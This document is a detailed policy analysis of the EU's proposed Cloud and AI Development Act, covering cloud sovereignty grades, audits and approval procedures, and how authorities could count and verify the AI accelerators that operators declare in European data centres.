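Article 15 would require the Commission to "identify and monitor" the compute capacity available in the Union, the demand for data centre capacity, and the gap between them. It doesn't define compute capacity, choose a unit or set a date for the first measurement. Operators would not have to report anything under it, and the Commission would have no power to introduce a reporting form later.

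The explanatory memorandum says the monitoring would build on the yearly exercise for the EU's Digital Decade targets. According to the preamble, the Commission may use the results to recommend measures to member states. Neither passage states where the figures would come from.

The financial statement attached to the proposal is more ambitious. Its indicators include:

- installed computing capacity in each member state, in megawatts of IT load
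- total general-purpose and AI computing, measured also in FLOPs (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a chip performs)
- the share of the EU's installed capacity that European providers own
- the share of capacity that is idle

The list gives no source for these figures, although the second would require something close to a chip register. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so 8,000 of them in Frankfurt would add about 8 × 10¹⁸. That calculation requires knowing how many accelerators of each model a site has, and power figures are a poor substitute.

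The ownership indicator could also mislead. If the German property company counts as a "provider", the Frankfurt hall would raise Europe's share of capacity, even though a US company controls every server in it.

The Commission needs these numbers to check progress toward its target. In the proposal's memorandum it promises to triple capacity within five to seven years, while in the financial statement it aims for at least a tripling by 2030. If the baseline is the 12,400 megawatts that the Commission's consultants estimated for 2025, the target is about 37,200 megawatts. A 10% error in the baseline would change the target by more than 3,700 megawatts.

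### Where else the figures could come from

Several other articles would give public authorities some information about data centres. Member states would designate "acceleration zones", where operators could get data centre permits faster, and would have to analyse the zones' energy needs at least every three years where appropriate. Operators could ask a single information point for help with permits and grid connections. Companies seeking "strategic project" status would have to show that they met criteria such as using European-designed chips or easing a local shortage of computing.

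These sources would mainly cover new projects, and only operators that wanted help would contact the information point. The proposal also takes its definition of a data centre operator from the EU's energy reporting rules, which treat the landlord of a leased hall as its operator. An official helping with the Frankfurt project could learn how much power the building needed without learning which company would fill it with servers.

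Public computing would be easier to track. The Act would create a "EuroCloud Federation" through which public bodies could share their own data centres and cloud services, with a catalogue of what is available. But membership would be voluntary, and the catalogue would leave out commercial clouds.

The most promising power is in Article 29, which lets the Commission ask cloud providers for "all the necessary information", but only to write the method that governments will use to assess the risks of public bodies' cloud services. The Act's penalties for cloud providers apply to a different chapter, so a provider that refused such a request would not face a fine under them.

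That leaves estimates from outside experts, like the consultants' capacity figure in the impact assessment. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews such assessments inside the Commission, gave a positive third opinion on the file, *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The European Commission reports that the board still asked for improvements. Unless Parliament and the Council add a reporting duty, the Commission would probably have to buy another study each time it wanted to update the capacity figure.

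The planned staff could manage studies but could not inspect many data centres. The Commission expects the whole Act to require the equivalent of 25 full-time posts, 15 of them filled by existing staff. The 25 posts would also cover writing guidance and detailed rules, maintaining the list of approved services and organising joint purchasing. If four of the 25 staff worked only on measuring capacity, each would have to follow about 550 of the EU's estimated 2,199 data centres. Public bodies would pay fees for joint purchasing and shared cloud capacity, but the proposal has no equivalent of the fees that cloud providers pay for financial supervision.

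### Four grades of cloud service

The grades are called "Union assurance levels". Each one includes the requirements of those below it. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria, the most important of which are:

| Level | Location | Foreign control of the provider | Protection from foreign law | Who checks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider, equipment and customer data in the EU | Allowed | The home country must not require early reports of software flaws to its authorities | The provider |
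| 2 | Staff, subcontractors and technical support also in the EU | Allowed with safeguards | Safeguards must prevent foreign access to data, disruption of the service and enforcement of foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not accept | An independent auditor |
| 3 | As level 2, with staff who are EU citizens | Forbidden unless the Commission has approved the country | The same safeguards for providers from approved countries | An independent auditor |
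| 4 | As level 3, with stricter rules for sensitive data | Forbidden | No foreign company or government may have effective control over the software | An independent auditor |

At the first three levels, a public customer can ask for its data to be held elsewhere, and at level 1 it can ask the same for the equipment. Level 2 providers must be able to supply staff who are EU citizens if a customer decides it needs them.

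The US provider's service in Frankfurt could probably reach level 1 while engineers in Seattle managed the servers, because that level has no rule on where the provider's own staff work. At level 2, the provider would have to move that server management to Europe. It would also have to give the auditor a complete list of the service's software components, allow audits of the source code of important foreign components, and have a plan for replacing them if a foreign government restricted their use.

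The annexes exclude hardware from the criteria, so none of the levels requires European chips, and even a level 4 service could run entirely on Nvidia accelerators. That may be unavoidable, given how few alternatives exist, but a service with the highest grade could still depend on US export policy for new chips.

Public bodies would have to use at least level 1. Member states would assess which public activities, such as defence, policing or parts of healthcare, matter for public order, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. A body that had to change provider would get up to 12 months to move. It could buy an ungraded service if no adequate graded one existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable offers, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive.

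Private companies could do similar assessments voluntarily, so the French developer in Frankfurt could keep renting servers from a provider with no grade. The Commission could later require the assessments in critical sectors such as energy.

### What an auditor would see

Suppose the US provider wants a level 2 grade for a service it sells to German ministries from the Frankfurt hall. It chooses and pays an auditing firm, which must be independent. The firm cannot have sold the provider related services in the previous 12 months, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The rules on returning auditors need redrafting, because one bars a firm that has done such an audit for the provider in the previous ten years, while another lets the same firm carry out the yearly review.

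Under Article 20, the provider must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. If the auditor can't examine something, the audit report must explain why.

To confirm that the equipment is in the EU, the auditor should ask for the exact address of every site, an asset register, and records that identify the servers and their locations. The annexes also suggest purchase invoices and delivery notes. The asset register would provide the opening stock for a material balance like Euratom's, and the delivery notes would document receipts. The main gaps would be records of removals and a physical count.

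A provider seeking level 2, 3 or 4 would then have to submit everything it gave the auditor to the competent authority in the country where it has its main establishment. If that authority intended to approve the service, it would have to share the evidence with the authorities of the other member states, so all 27 governments could in principle receive a list of the servers in Frankfurt.

Such a list would still be a weak basis for counting chips. The provider might run 8,000 H100s in the hall but use only 1,000 for the audited service, so the register could omit the other 7,000. If two audited services shared those 1,000 chips, adding their registers together would count them twice.

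The audit is also a weak check on the amount of equipment because its purpose is to verify location. An auditor checking that all equipment is in Europe would look for servers in Virginia, so the provider could leave 500 Frankfurt accelerators off the list without risking its grade. An auditor checking a count would have to look for such omissions.

It is also unclear how much hardware information the auditor could demand. The opening of Annex II excludes hardware from both the criteria and the list of evidence, but that list later defines "assets" as hardware and software. The drafters most likely wanted to avoid judging where hardware was made while still checking where it is located. However, a provider that wanted to keep its inventory secret could argue that all hardware is excluded.

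### Approval by the provider's home authority

The authority in the provider's main country of establishment has 60 days to assess an application. If it is satisfied, the other member states have another 60 days to object or ask for clarification. Without objections or requests for clarification, approval would therefore take about four months, and the grade would then be valid across the EU.

If another authority objects, the home authority could keep other governments waiting while it considers the objection. If it still wants to approve the service, the objector can refer the dispute to the Commission, whose decision is binding.

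This procedure could give a few small countries great influence over American services. The Microsoft and Google companies under EU financial supervision are in Ireland, and the Amazon one is in Luxembourg. If these are also the providers' main establishments for cloud services, German officials who doubted a grade would have to persuade Irish or Luxembourg officials to investigate, and those officials would have two months to respond.

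The home authority's inspection powers are fairly broad. When it suspects an infringement, it can demand information and inspect any premises that a provider uses for its business, or ask a court or another authority to arrange the inspection. The word "uses" should cover a leased hall, which is an improvement on the narrower wording in the EU's financial supervision rules. The authority can also impose fines and repeated penalties, although each member state would set the amounts.

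These powers are for enforcing the grades, not for counting compute. A provider can also avoid most of the scrutiny by not applying for a grade. It would lose public customers, which might be expensive, but the Act would not require it to let an auditor see its remaining data centres.

### The six conditions for level 3

A foreign-controlled provider can apply for level 3 only if the Commission has approved its home country under Article 18. The country must meet six conditions:

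1. The EU has formally recognised its protection of personal data as adequate.
2. It cannot use its control over the provider in ways that conflict with the Data Act's limits on foreign access to non-personal data.
3. It has no measures to make the provider degrade or interrupt a service, or to make it apply sanctions that EU or national law does not regard as legitimate.
4. It has no measures that impede the provider from supplying state-of-the-art technology.
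5. Its market is open to EU cloud providers.
6. It gives EU-controlled providers equivalent access to public contracts for cloud services.

The United States partly meets the first condition. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which governs transatlantic transfers of personal data, covers only American companies that certify their compliance. According to the preamble, the Commission should check whether a data-transfer decision covers a whole country or only certified organisations, so this limit would count against a general approval.

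The second condition is harder to meet. A US criminal warrant might satisfy the Data Act, but Section 702 surveillance probably would not.

The third condition seems to rule out the United States, given the sanctions that led to the International Criminal Court's prosecutor losing his Microsoft account and the June 2026 order to Anthropic to cut off foreign users. US export controls on advanced chips and on remote access to them also make the fourth condition difficult to meet.

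The last two conditions are more open to argument. The United States has no general ban on European cloud companies, but officials would have to compare the two sides' procurement rules in detail. The outcome would hardly matter, because a country has to meet all six. Under the text as proposed, a service controlled by Amazon, Microsoft or Google could not get above level 2 unless US law changed or the Commission interpreted the conditions very generously.

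The Commission may have to read the conditions generously for other countries too. Many democracies can order a company to suspend a service in an emergency, and a literal reading of the third condition would exclude them all. Before making the proposal, the Commission discussed its options with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. If it approved any of them despite such powers, the US government could ask why the same powers disqualified the United States. Representatives of the member states would also have a say in each approval.

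American companies could fail to qualify even for level 2 if auditors are strict. Auditors should ask a foreign-controlled provider to show that it is unable to comply "legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request for customer data. A US parent can normally replace the managers of its European subsidiary and instruct the new ones, so a strict auditor could conclude that no subsidiary passes. A more lenient one might accept encryption with keys that only the customer holds, combined with European staff to whom the parent cannot give access to the systems. The value of the grading system to hyperscalers depends on which view auditors take.

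### Amazon's European cloud, Bleu and S3NS

American technology companies already sell cloud services designed to address European concerns about sovereignty, using two main models. In one, the American company owns the service, as Amazon does with its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026 with its first data centres in the German state of Brandenburg. In the other, it supplies its technology to a locally controlled company, as Microsoft has done with Bleu and Google with S3NS, both in France.

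| Service | Who controls the company | Who runs it | Who supplies the main software and updates | Highest level it could plausibly reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon, through German subsidiaries | Amazon staff in the EU | Amazon | 2 |
| Bleu | Orange and Capgemini | Bleu | Microsoft | 3 |
| S3NS | Thales | S3NS | Google | 3 |

The last column is an inference from the proposed criteria, since nobody can apply for a grade yet.

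Cloud providers have launched "tailored versions" of their services. In recital 48 of the proposal, the European Commission says these do not solve the main problems, which are the reach of foreign laws and the possibility that someone abroad could degrade or interrupt the service.

Amazon says that its European cloud is physically and legally separate from its other regions, and that staff in the EU could keep it running without a connection to the rest of the company. Those staff also have access to a copy of the source code needed to maintain it. Microsoft has promised to challenge in court any government order to suspend its European cloud operations.

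Amazon's arrangements seem to offer serious protection against interruption. European staff with working servers and the source code could keep customers online for some time, even without new features. The arrangements are less convincing against a demand for data, because a US court could still order Amazon to make its German subsidiary produce the data it holds. Amazon would then have to rely on its claim that its staff are technically unable to read customers' data. Microsoft's promise to go to court is useful, but the company could lose.

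The recital's criticism applies less well to Bleu and S3NS. A US court that ordered Microsoft to produce a French ministry's files would find that Microsoft did not own the company holding them. The remaining danger comes from the software. If the US government forbade Microsoft or Google to send updates, the French companies could keep running the versions they had, but security flaws would accumulate. A hostile update is also possible in theory, so the French operators' own checks before installing new software are important.

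Details in the European Commission's annexes would determine whether the French-controlled companies could obtain level 3. Under a note in the evidence list, joint ventures with foreign companies can qualify. But the test of foreign control covers not only shareholdings but also long-term supply agreements that give a software maker a similar degree of influence. An auditor would have to decide whether Microsoft's contract with Bleu gives Microsoft that much influence.

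The level 3 rule that bars foreign-controlled companies from providing technical support for the service may be the hardest to meet. If Bleu's engineers found a fault that only Microsoft understood, they could probably receive a corrected version of the software, but a Microsoft engineer could not help them repair the running system. Level 4 looks impossible for both companies as long as Microsoft and Google decide how the underlying software develops.

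A chip register would classify these services differently than the grading system would. It would list the accelerators in Amazon's Brandenburg data centres as American-controlled, however separate the staff were, and those run by Bleu or S3NS as French-operated. Compiling it would not require deciding whether Microsoft's supply contract amounted to control.

### What the negotiators disagree about

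Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) predicts that the sovereignty framework will be one of the main points of contention between Parliament and the Council.

The member states have already accepted the general idea. The Council adopted conclusions in December 2025 that asked for common criteria for sovereign cloud services to address the extraterritorial effects of foreign laws. Agreeing on how strict the criteria should be is harder. The EU has worked for years on a cybersecurity certificate for cloud services and still hasn't adopted one. The European Commission concluded from this that it should separate sovereignty from technical security, which is why the new levels have their own criteria.

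Before the proposal, the Commission received 436 responses to its public consultation, held more than 100 bilateral meetings, and met separately with the heads of European cloud companies and with the American Chamber of Commerce. The commercial interests are fairly clear from the text. European cloud companies that write their own software would gain most if level 4 were used often, while Orange, Capgemini and Thales have reason to protect the joint-venture route to level 3. Amazon would want governments to accept level 2 for as many purposes as possible.

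The preference for European suppliers is modest outside the levels. When public bodies buy innovative cloud or AI systems, they would have to consider how much a bid helps the European industry. The preamble suggests a maximum of 15 out of 120 points (12.5%) for this criterion, which may not decide the contract.

American officials could object that Article 18 would exclude companies because of their home country's laws. The dispute could reach the World Trade Organization, whose procurement agreement limits discrimination against suppliers from participating countries. The Commission relies on an exception for measures necessary to protect public order. That argument looks strong for a defence ministry's secret files, but it would be harder to justify requiring level 3 for a school's timetable. This is probably why the proposal makes governments assess each activity first. Washington could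 also press its case through tariffs, as it has with other European digital rules.

A duty to report chips would raise fewer of these problems. It could apply equally to Amazon, OVHcloud and a public computing centre, and no company would lose a contract because of its nationality. The hyperscalers might still not accept it, since they keep the number of chips in each region confidential. But they would find it difficult to call the rule protectionist if it also covered their European competitors.

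### A list of services and an estimate

As proposed, the Act would produce a public list of graded cloud services and an official estimate of Europe's computing capacity, but no account of its AI chips. A ministry could use the list to help choose a supplier. The list would show a planner that a service was at level 2, for example, but not how many accelerators it ran on.

Parliament and the Council could make Article 15 the start of an EU compute account by adding a few provisions. The most important would require whoever controls the servers to report each year how many accelerators they contain and which parent company the operator belongs to, a duty missing from the energy database. This duty should cover servers used by private as well as public customers, and it should have its own penalties because the existing ones apply only to the grading system. A further clause could let the Commission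 check the reports against audit evidence, so that it could detect when a provider declared 500 chips at a site after showing an auditor 1,000.

A uniform reporting duty would have to rest on the EU's power to remove obstacles in the single market, which is part of the proposal's legal basis. The proposal also relies on the EU's power to support industry, but that power does not allow the EU to harmonise national laws. Parliament and the Council could argue that 27 different national reporting schemes would burden companies operating across borders, but this argument would be stronger if several member states were already planning such schemes.

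Leaving the question until the Act's first review, due four years after the Act enters into force, also has a drawback. If the Act entered into force in 2027, the review would come in 2031. By 2030, a year earlier, capacity is expected to have at least tripled, according to the financial statement.

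## Checking what a foreign operator declares

If Parliament and the Council made cloud providers report their accelerators, an EU body would still have to check whether the reports were true. Its inspectors could count equipment in data halls, compare the provider's figures with records that other companies keep, or ask the provider for more data. European authorities could do some of these checks alone, but others would need the cooperation of the provider or a US chip maker.

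### Cloud providers as intermediaries

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues propose that governments use cloud providers much as they use banks, which identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. A cloud provider would do the same for the few customers that rent enough accelerators to train the most advanced AI models. It would also help protect those models from theft, and could cut off customers that broke the rules.

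As a record-keeper, the provider would mostly retain data it already collects, but as a verifier it would have to test what customers tell it. For example, if a developer claimed to be training several small models, the provider would check whether the usage looked more like one large training run, and alert the regulator if it did.

The paper sets out what providers can observe, drawing on their privacy policies and on conversations with them:

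| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | Yes | Yes, with false details |
| Which hardware the customer rented, and for how long | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably by slowing the work down |
| How busy each accelerator is | Some providers do | Partly, probably by slowing the work down |
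| Code, training data and model settings | Not normally | The provider doesn't see it |

Billing records are enough for a rough estimate of how much computing a customer has used. Suppose the French developer rents 8,000 H100s in Frankfurt for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and its software achieves 40% of the chips' peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second:

8,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations

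The provider knows the exact number of chips and the rental period, but may have to guess the 40%. Even without that figure, it can calculate that the total is at most about 6.2 × 10²⁵.

It is harder to tell what kind of work the chips are doing. A large training run typically keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, with heavy traffic between them and little to the internet. The paper cites an experiment in which software distinguished AI workloads across ten types of model with 95% accuracy, using measurements from individual servers. But researchers had mostly run these workloads under standardised conditions, and nobody was trying to disguise them. Even a 5% error rate could be too high, because a provider that screened 200 large jobs a year would misclassify about ten and might report an innocent customer to a regulator.

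Providers generally can't tell which dataset a customer trained on or whether it ran a required safety test. Confidential computing might eventually let the customer prove such facts without revealing the rest of its work, but nobody has fully validated this in commercial use.

The arrangement is weakest when the provider and the developer are close partners or the same company, as when Google trains its own models. The paper warns that they then have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". It suggests more outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and possibly licences for providers. It also recommends spot checks on what providers declare about themselves, since their records are much weaker evidence there than they are about customers.

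### Which government would receive the reports

The paper develops its proposal for the United States, where President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 sought to make American cloud providers report foreign customers that trained very large models. The order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, four times the size of the French developer's training run. If the run had exceeded that threshold, the US provider would have reported work done in Frankfurt to the US government, with no duty to tell the French or German government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

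Heim and colleagues expected allies to object, and suggested that providers could instead report to the government of the allied country where the customer is domiciled, perhaps on condition of that government sharing some information with the United States. France would then receive reports on the French developer, but Germany, where the chips are, would not. This makes sense for supervising developers, but accounting for chips requires a territorial rule, under which a European body receives the figures for every accelerator in Frankfurt, whoever rents it.

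The US government is already making suppliers keep records for its own purposes. According to National Law Review, the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips requires a supplier that ships without a licence to warn the recipient that some later changes of use will need US permission. American cloud providers also give the government what Richardson and colleagues call a jurisdictional hook into computing hardware that has already left the country. A US provider could therefore have to report on the same Frankfurt data hall to two governments with different demands.

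### Who controls the evidence

A European body could combine several checks, which differ in what they prove and in whose cooperation they require:

| Check | What a good result shows | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting on site | The declared equipment is in the hall | European inspectors, with access from the operator or by legal order |
| Serial numbers and sales records | The operator has declared the chips that suppliers sent it | The chip maker and server manufacturers, mostly outside the EU |
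| Customs records | Computing equipment entered the EU | European authorities |
| Power metering | The site isn't running many more chips than declared | The grid operator or the landlord |
| Attestation | A chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, its built-in software | The operator and the chip maker |
| Location check | A chip is within a certain distance of a known server | The operator, the chip maker and whoever runs the server |
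| Usage logs | Which customer rented which machines | The operator |

The EU could carry out the customs and power checks, and enter a building by force to count the chips, even if the US government objected. But it would not learn from any of these measures who was using the chips.

### Counting a sample of servers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that inspectors use unique chip identifiers to confirm that the right chips are present, and count them to make sure that none are missing. They don't have to check every server. Suppose the US provider declares 10,000 servers, each with eight accelerators, but 100 of them are not there. The inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. A standard sampling formula gives the number of servers they need to pick at random:

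*n* = *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*d*))

Here *N* is the number of declared servers, *d* is the number missing, and 0.05 is the accepted risk of finding no gap at all:

*n* = 10,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/100)) ≈ 295

Each server the inspectors pick has about a 99% chance of being where it should be. The chance that all 295 are there is 0.99^295, or about 5%.

The size of the sample depends mainly on the share of servers that is missing:

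| Declared servers | Missing servers | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 295 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 (1%) | 299 |
| 10,000 | 10 (0.1%) | 2,589 |
| 10,000 | 1 (0.01%) | 9,500 |

A large provider is therefore not much harder to check than a small one if the inspectors only want to detect a 1% gap. At ten minutes per server, 295 checks would take about 49 hours. Detecting a gap of ten servers would take more than 430 hours.

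If the inspectors found all 295 servers, they would know only that a gap of 100 or more would probably have shown up, so others could still be missing. If one of the 295 was missing, it might be away for repair, so they would ask for the paperwork before drawing conclusions.

The calculation also assumes that the provider can't influence the sample. Inspectors should first obtain the full list of serial numbers and locations, then draw the sample and arrive before anyone has time to move equipment. If the servers were split between Frankfurt and Paris, the provider could show inspectors the same machines twice, so they would need to visit both sites on the same day or put seals on the servers. Someone could also copy a label, so it would help to verify the identity of some chips electronically.

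This method tests only what the provider has declared, because the sample is drawn from the provider's own list and cannot include a server missing from it. Inspectors can partly correct for this by also choosing rack positions at random and checking that whatever is installed there appears on the list. That would reveal undeclared servers in a hall they have already entered. Neither check would reveal a second hall in Warsaw that the provider had never declared, even if inspectors checked all 10,000 servers on the list.

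### Finding what is not on the list

Suppliers' sales records are the best way to check a foreign provider's declaration. If a US provider declared 8,000 H100s in Europe but its suppliers had shipped it 9,000 there, the provider would have to explain what had happened to the other 1,000.

Nvidia mostly sells its accelerators to manufacturers that build them into servers for cloud providers. Its records may therefore show which manufacturer bought a chip but not which data centre received it, so the EU body would also need the manufacturer's records. It would lose track of a chip later sold to another data centre unless the parties had to report the sale. Google and Amazon also design some of their own accelerators. For those chips, the operator is also the company that designed the chip, so the EU body would need independent records from the factories that made the chips and assembled the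 servers.

Customs authorities see equipment arriving from outside the EU, including servers that a provider ships to itself without a sale. But an import declaration describes goods by category, value and quantity. It doesn't normally list serial numbers, and the categories are too broad to separate AI servers from other computers. A server that enters through Rotterdam can travel to Frankfurt without another customs declaration. Customs data could suggest that someone had imported far more equipment than the register listed, but they probably wouldn't show where it went.

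People are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of evidence for verifying AI agreements, three of which rely on staff or intelligence work: whistleblower programmes, interviews with employees, and national intelligence agencies. These three need relatively little preparation. The other three use features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power, and states would have to solve many technical problems before they could trust them. How well a whistleblower programme works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

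I think this approach suits Europe fairly well. A US provider can keep its inventory in Seattle, but it needs electricians and technicians in Warsaw to run a hall there. The EU body could offer these workers legal protection and a confidential reporting channel. It would depend on member states for intelligence, and they might not want to reveal how they had found a site.

### What a power meter adds

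*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the term "power accounting" for checking declared chips against electricity use. This is harder when the US provider leases its hall, because the grid operator's meter covers every tenant in the building. The EU body would need the landlord's readings for the provider's part. The provider doesn't have to supply its chip count or its electricity use.

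This check can miss more chips at bigger sites. If inspectors can predict a site's electricity consumption to within 5%, and each H100 needs one kilowatt, about 400 undeclared H100s could go undetected at an 8-megawatt site. At a 100-megawatt site, the number would be 5,000, which is enough for a large training run. A meter would also miss chips in storage, because they use no electricity.

Power readings reveal even less about what the chips are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would have inspectors measure power, heat and network traffic at declared sites. According to the commentary, measurements from outside a data centre offer only "some clues" about what is happening inside. Reasonable assurance would probably require a combination of tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms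 and inspectors in the building. The draft would also let inspectors rerun declared workloads to check whether they produce the claimed results. This goes well beyond counting, since inspectors would need the developer's code and data.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's free monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, is the closest thing today to a remote chip inspection. The operator installs a small program on each server, and the program sends data about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The program can only read data, so Nvidia can't use it to switch a chip off, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

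Nvidia describes how the software uses attestation, in which a chip makes a cryptographically signed statement about its own identity or condition:

1. The program collects measurements of the chip's configuration.
2. The chip signs them with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia.
3. An Nvidia service compares the measurements with the values it expects.
4. The operator sees whether the chip passed or failed.

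The software repeats this check daily or on demand. A pass is good evidence that a real Nvidia chip is present and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, which is more than an inspector can learn from a label. It isn't evidence that the list is complete, because the operator decides which servers to enrol. Attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The H100 belongs to the older Hopper generation, so the software could monitor the 8,000 H100s in Frankfurt but not attest them.

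Nvidia's location check combines these security features with timing measurements. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, published before the software's release, it estimates a chip's position from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a message from a server in Frankfurt makes the round trip to a chip in four milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 kilometres away, which rules out Virginia and Singapore but not Amsterdam or Luxembourg. An operator could make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but could make it seem closer only by getting another device to sign in its place.

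A check like this could confirm that a chip was in Europe, but an inspector would still have to find the data hall that housed it. The EU could run its own timing servers and, in principle, compare the attestation results itself, but it would have to rely on Nvidia for the certificates and the expected values. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges of on-chip verification. China's cybersecurity regulator has already asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States a back door into its chips, which Nvidia denies.

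The software was voluntary when Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026, and Jacobs judged it unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. But in early November, Nvidia made it compulsory for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want to be official partners, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require all non-US neoclouds to use it, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

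At that point the software monitored more than 100,000 GPUs, or roughly 0.5% of Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of the world's frontier AI chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not said when the new duty starts or exactly how it will verify locations. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties.

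The new requirement covers European neoclouds but leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose declarations matter most to a European register. It also supports inspections by BIS, the US export control agency, and gives European authorities no access to the results.

Accounts differ on who can see a chip's location. Jacobs writes that Nvidia can tell if its chips appear where they are not allowed. Infobae reports that, by default, operators don't have to share the location with Nvidia or the US government. Both could be accurate if access depends on how the operator sets up the software or what its contract requires. The EU could instead get data directly from operators, since the software lets them download reports on their GPUs and the results of the integrity checks. A compute law could require every operator in Europe, including the hyperscalers, to submit these reports for the chips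 that support them.

Nvidia also visits customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are still there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said Nvidia counted every unit at the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation in the United States and Singapore. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025, Nvidia promised to visit again, but in November 2026 it declined to say whether it had, Infobae reports. A chip maker's count could be very useful to a European inspector, but only if the chip maker had to share it.

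### Comparing usage with AI Act reports

Usage logs come from the operator, so a European body would want to compare them with evidence from the operator's customers, such as invoices or records of training compute. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document how much computing they used for training and to give the Commission that information on request, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model's training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

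The French developer's 90-day run in Frankfurt would cross the threshold after about 36 days. Suppose the developer reports a total of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That total is consistent with the US provider's log if the log shows that the developer rented 8,000 H100s for the whole period. If the log shows only 2,000, the total is too high, because 2,000 H100s running at peak speed for 90 days would perform only 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Either one of the records is wrong or some of the training took place elsewhere.

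A smaller discrepancy could easily go unnoticed. With 4,000 chips, the developer would have had to run them at 80% of peak speed to reach the reported total, which is suspiciously efficient for a large training run but not impossible.

The comparison is also less useful when the log shows more computing than the developer has reported. Unexplained usage is normal because developers also use chips for experiments and for running finished models, neither of which has to appear as training in an AI Act report.

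It breaks down more seriously when the developer, its market and the chips are in different places:

| Case | AI Act report | Usage in European logs | Do the records match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A French developer trains in Frankfurt and sells in the EU | Yes | Yes | They should |
| A French developer trains in Virginia and sells in the EU | Yes | No | No, although nobody has broken a rule |
| A Brazilian developer trains in Frankfurt and sells only in Brazil | No | Yes | No, although nobody has broken a rule |
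| A US developer trains partly in Frankfurt and partly in Virginia, and sells in the EU | Yes, for the whole run | Only for the Frankfurt part | Only with figures from Virginia |

In the second case, the Commission would see a large training run with no European chips to account for it, as if the developer had used a secret data centre in Europe. In the third, thousands of chips in Frankfurt would run for months without a report, which could look like a secret project.

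The Act's list of required documentation does not include where a model was trained. The EU could solve much of the problem by asking developers to report each data centre or cloud region they used and the share of training done there. The French developer could supply its invoices for Virginia, and French authorities could demand them because the company is in France. For the Brazilian developer, the EU would need a rule requiring cloud providers to identify any customer that rents more than a certain number of accelerators in Europe.

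The American developer's figures would remain hard to check. The Commission could ask for the developer's training records because the developer sells the model in Europe, and it could compare the records of training done in Frankfurt with the provider's logs. But European inspectors have no right to enter a data centre in Virginia, so they would have to accept the company's figures for the training done there or ask the US government to check them.
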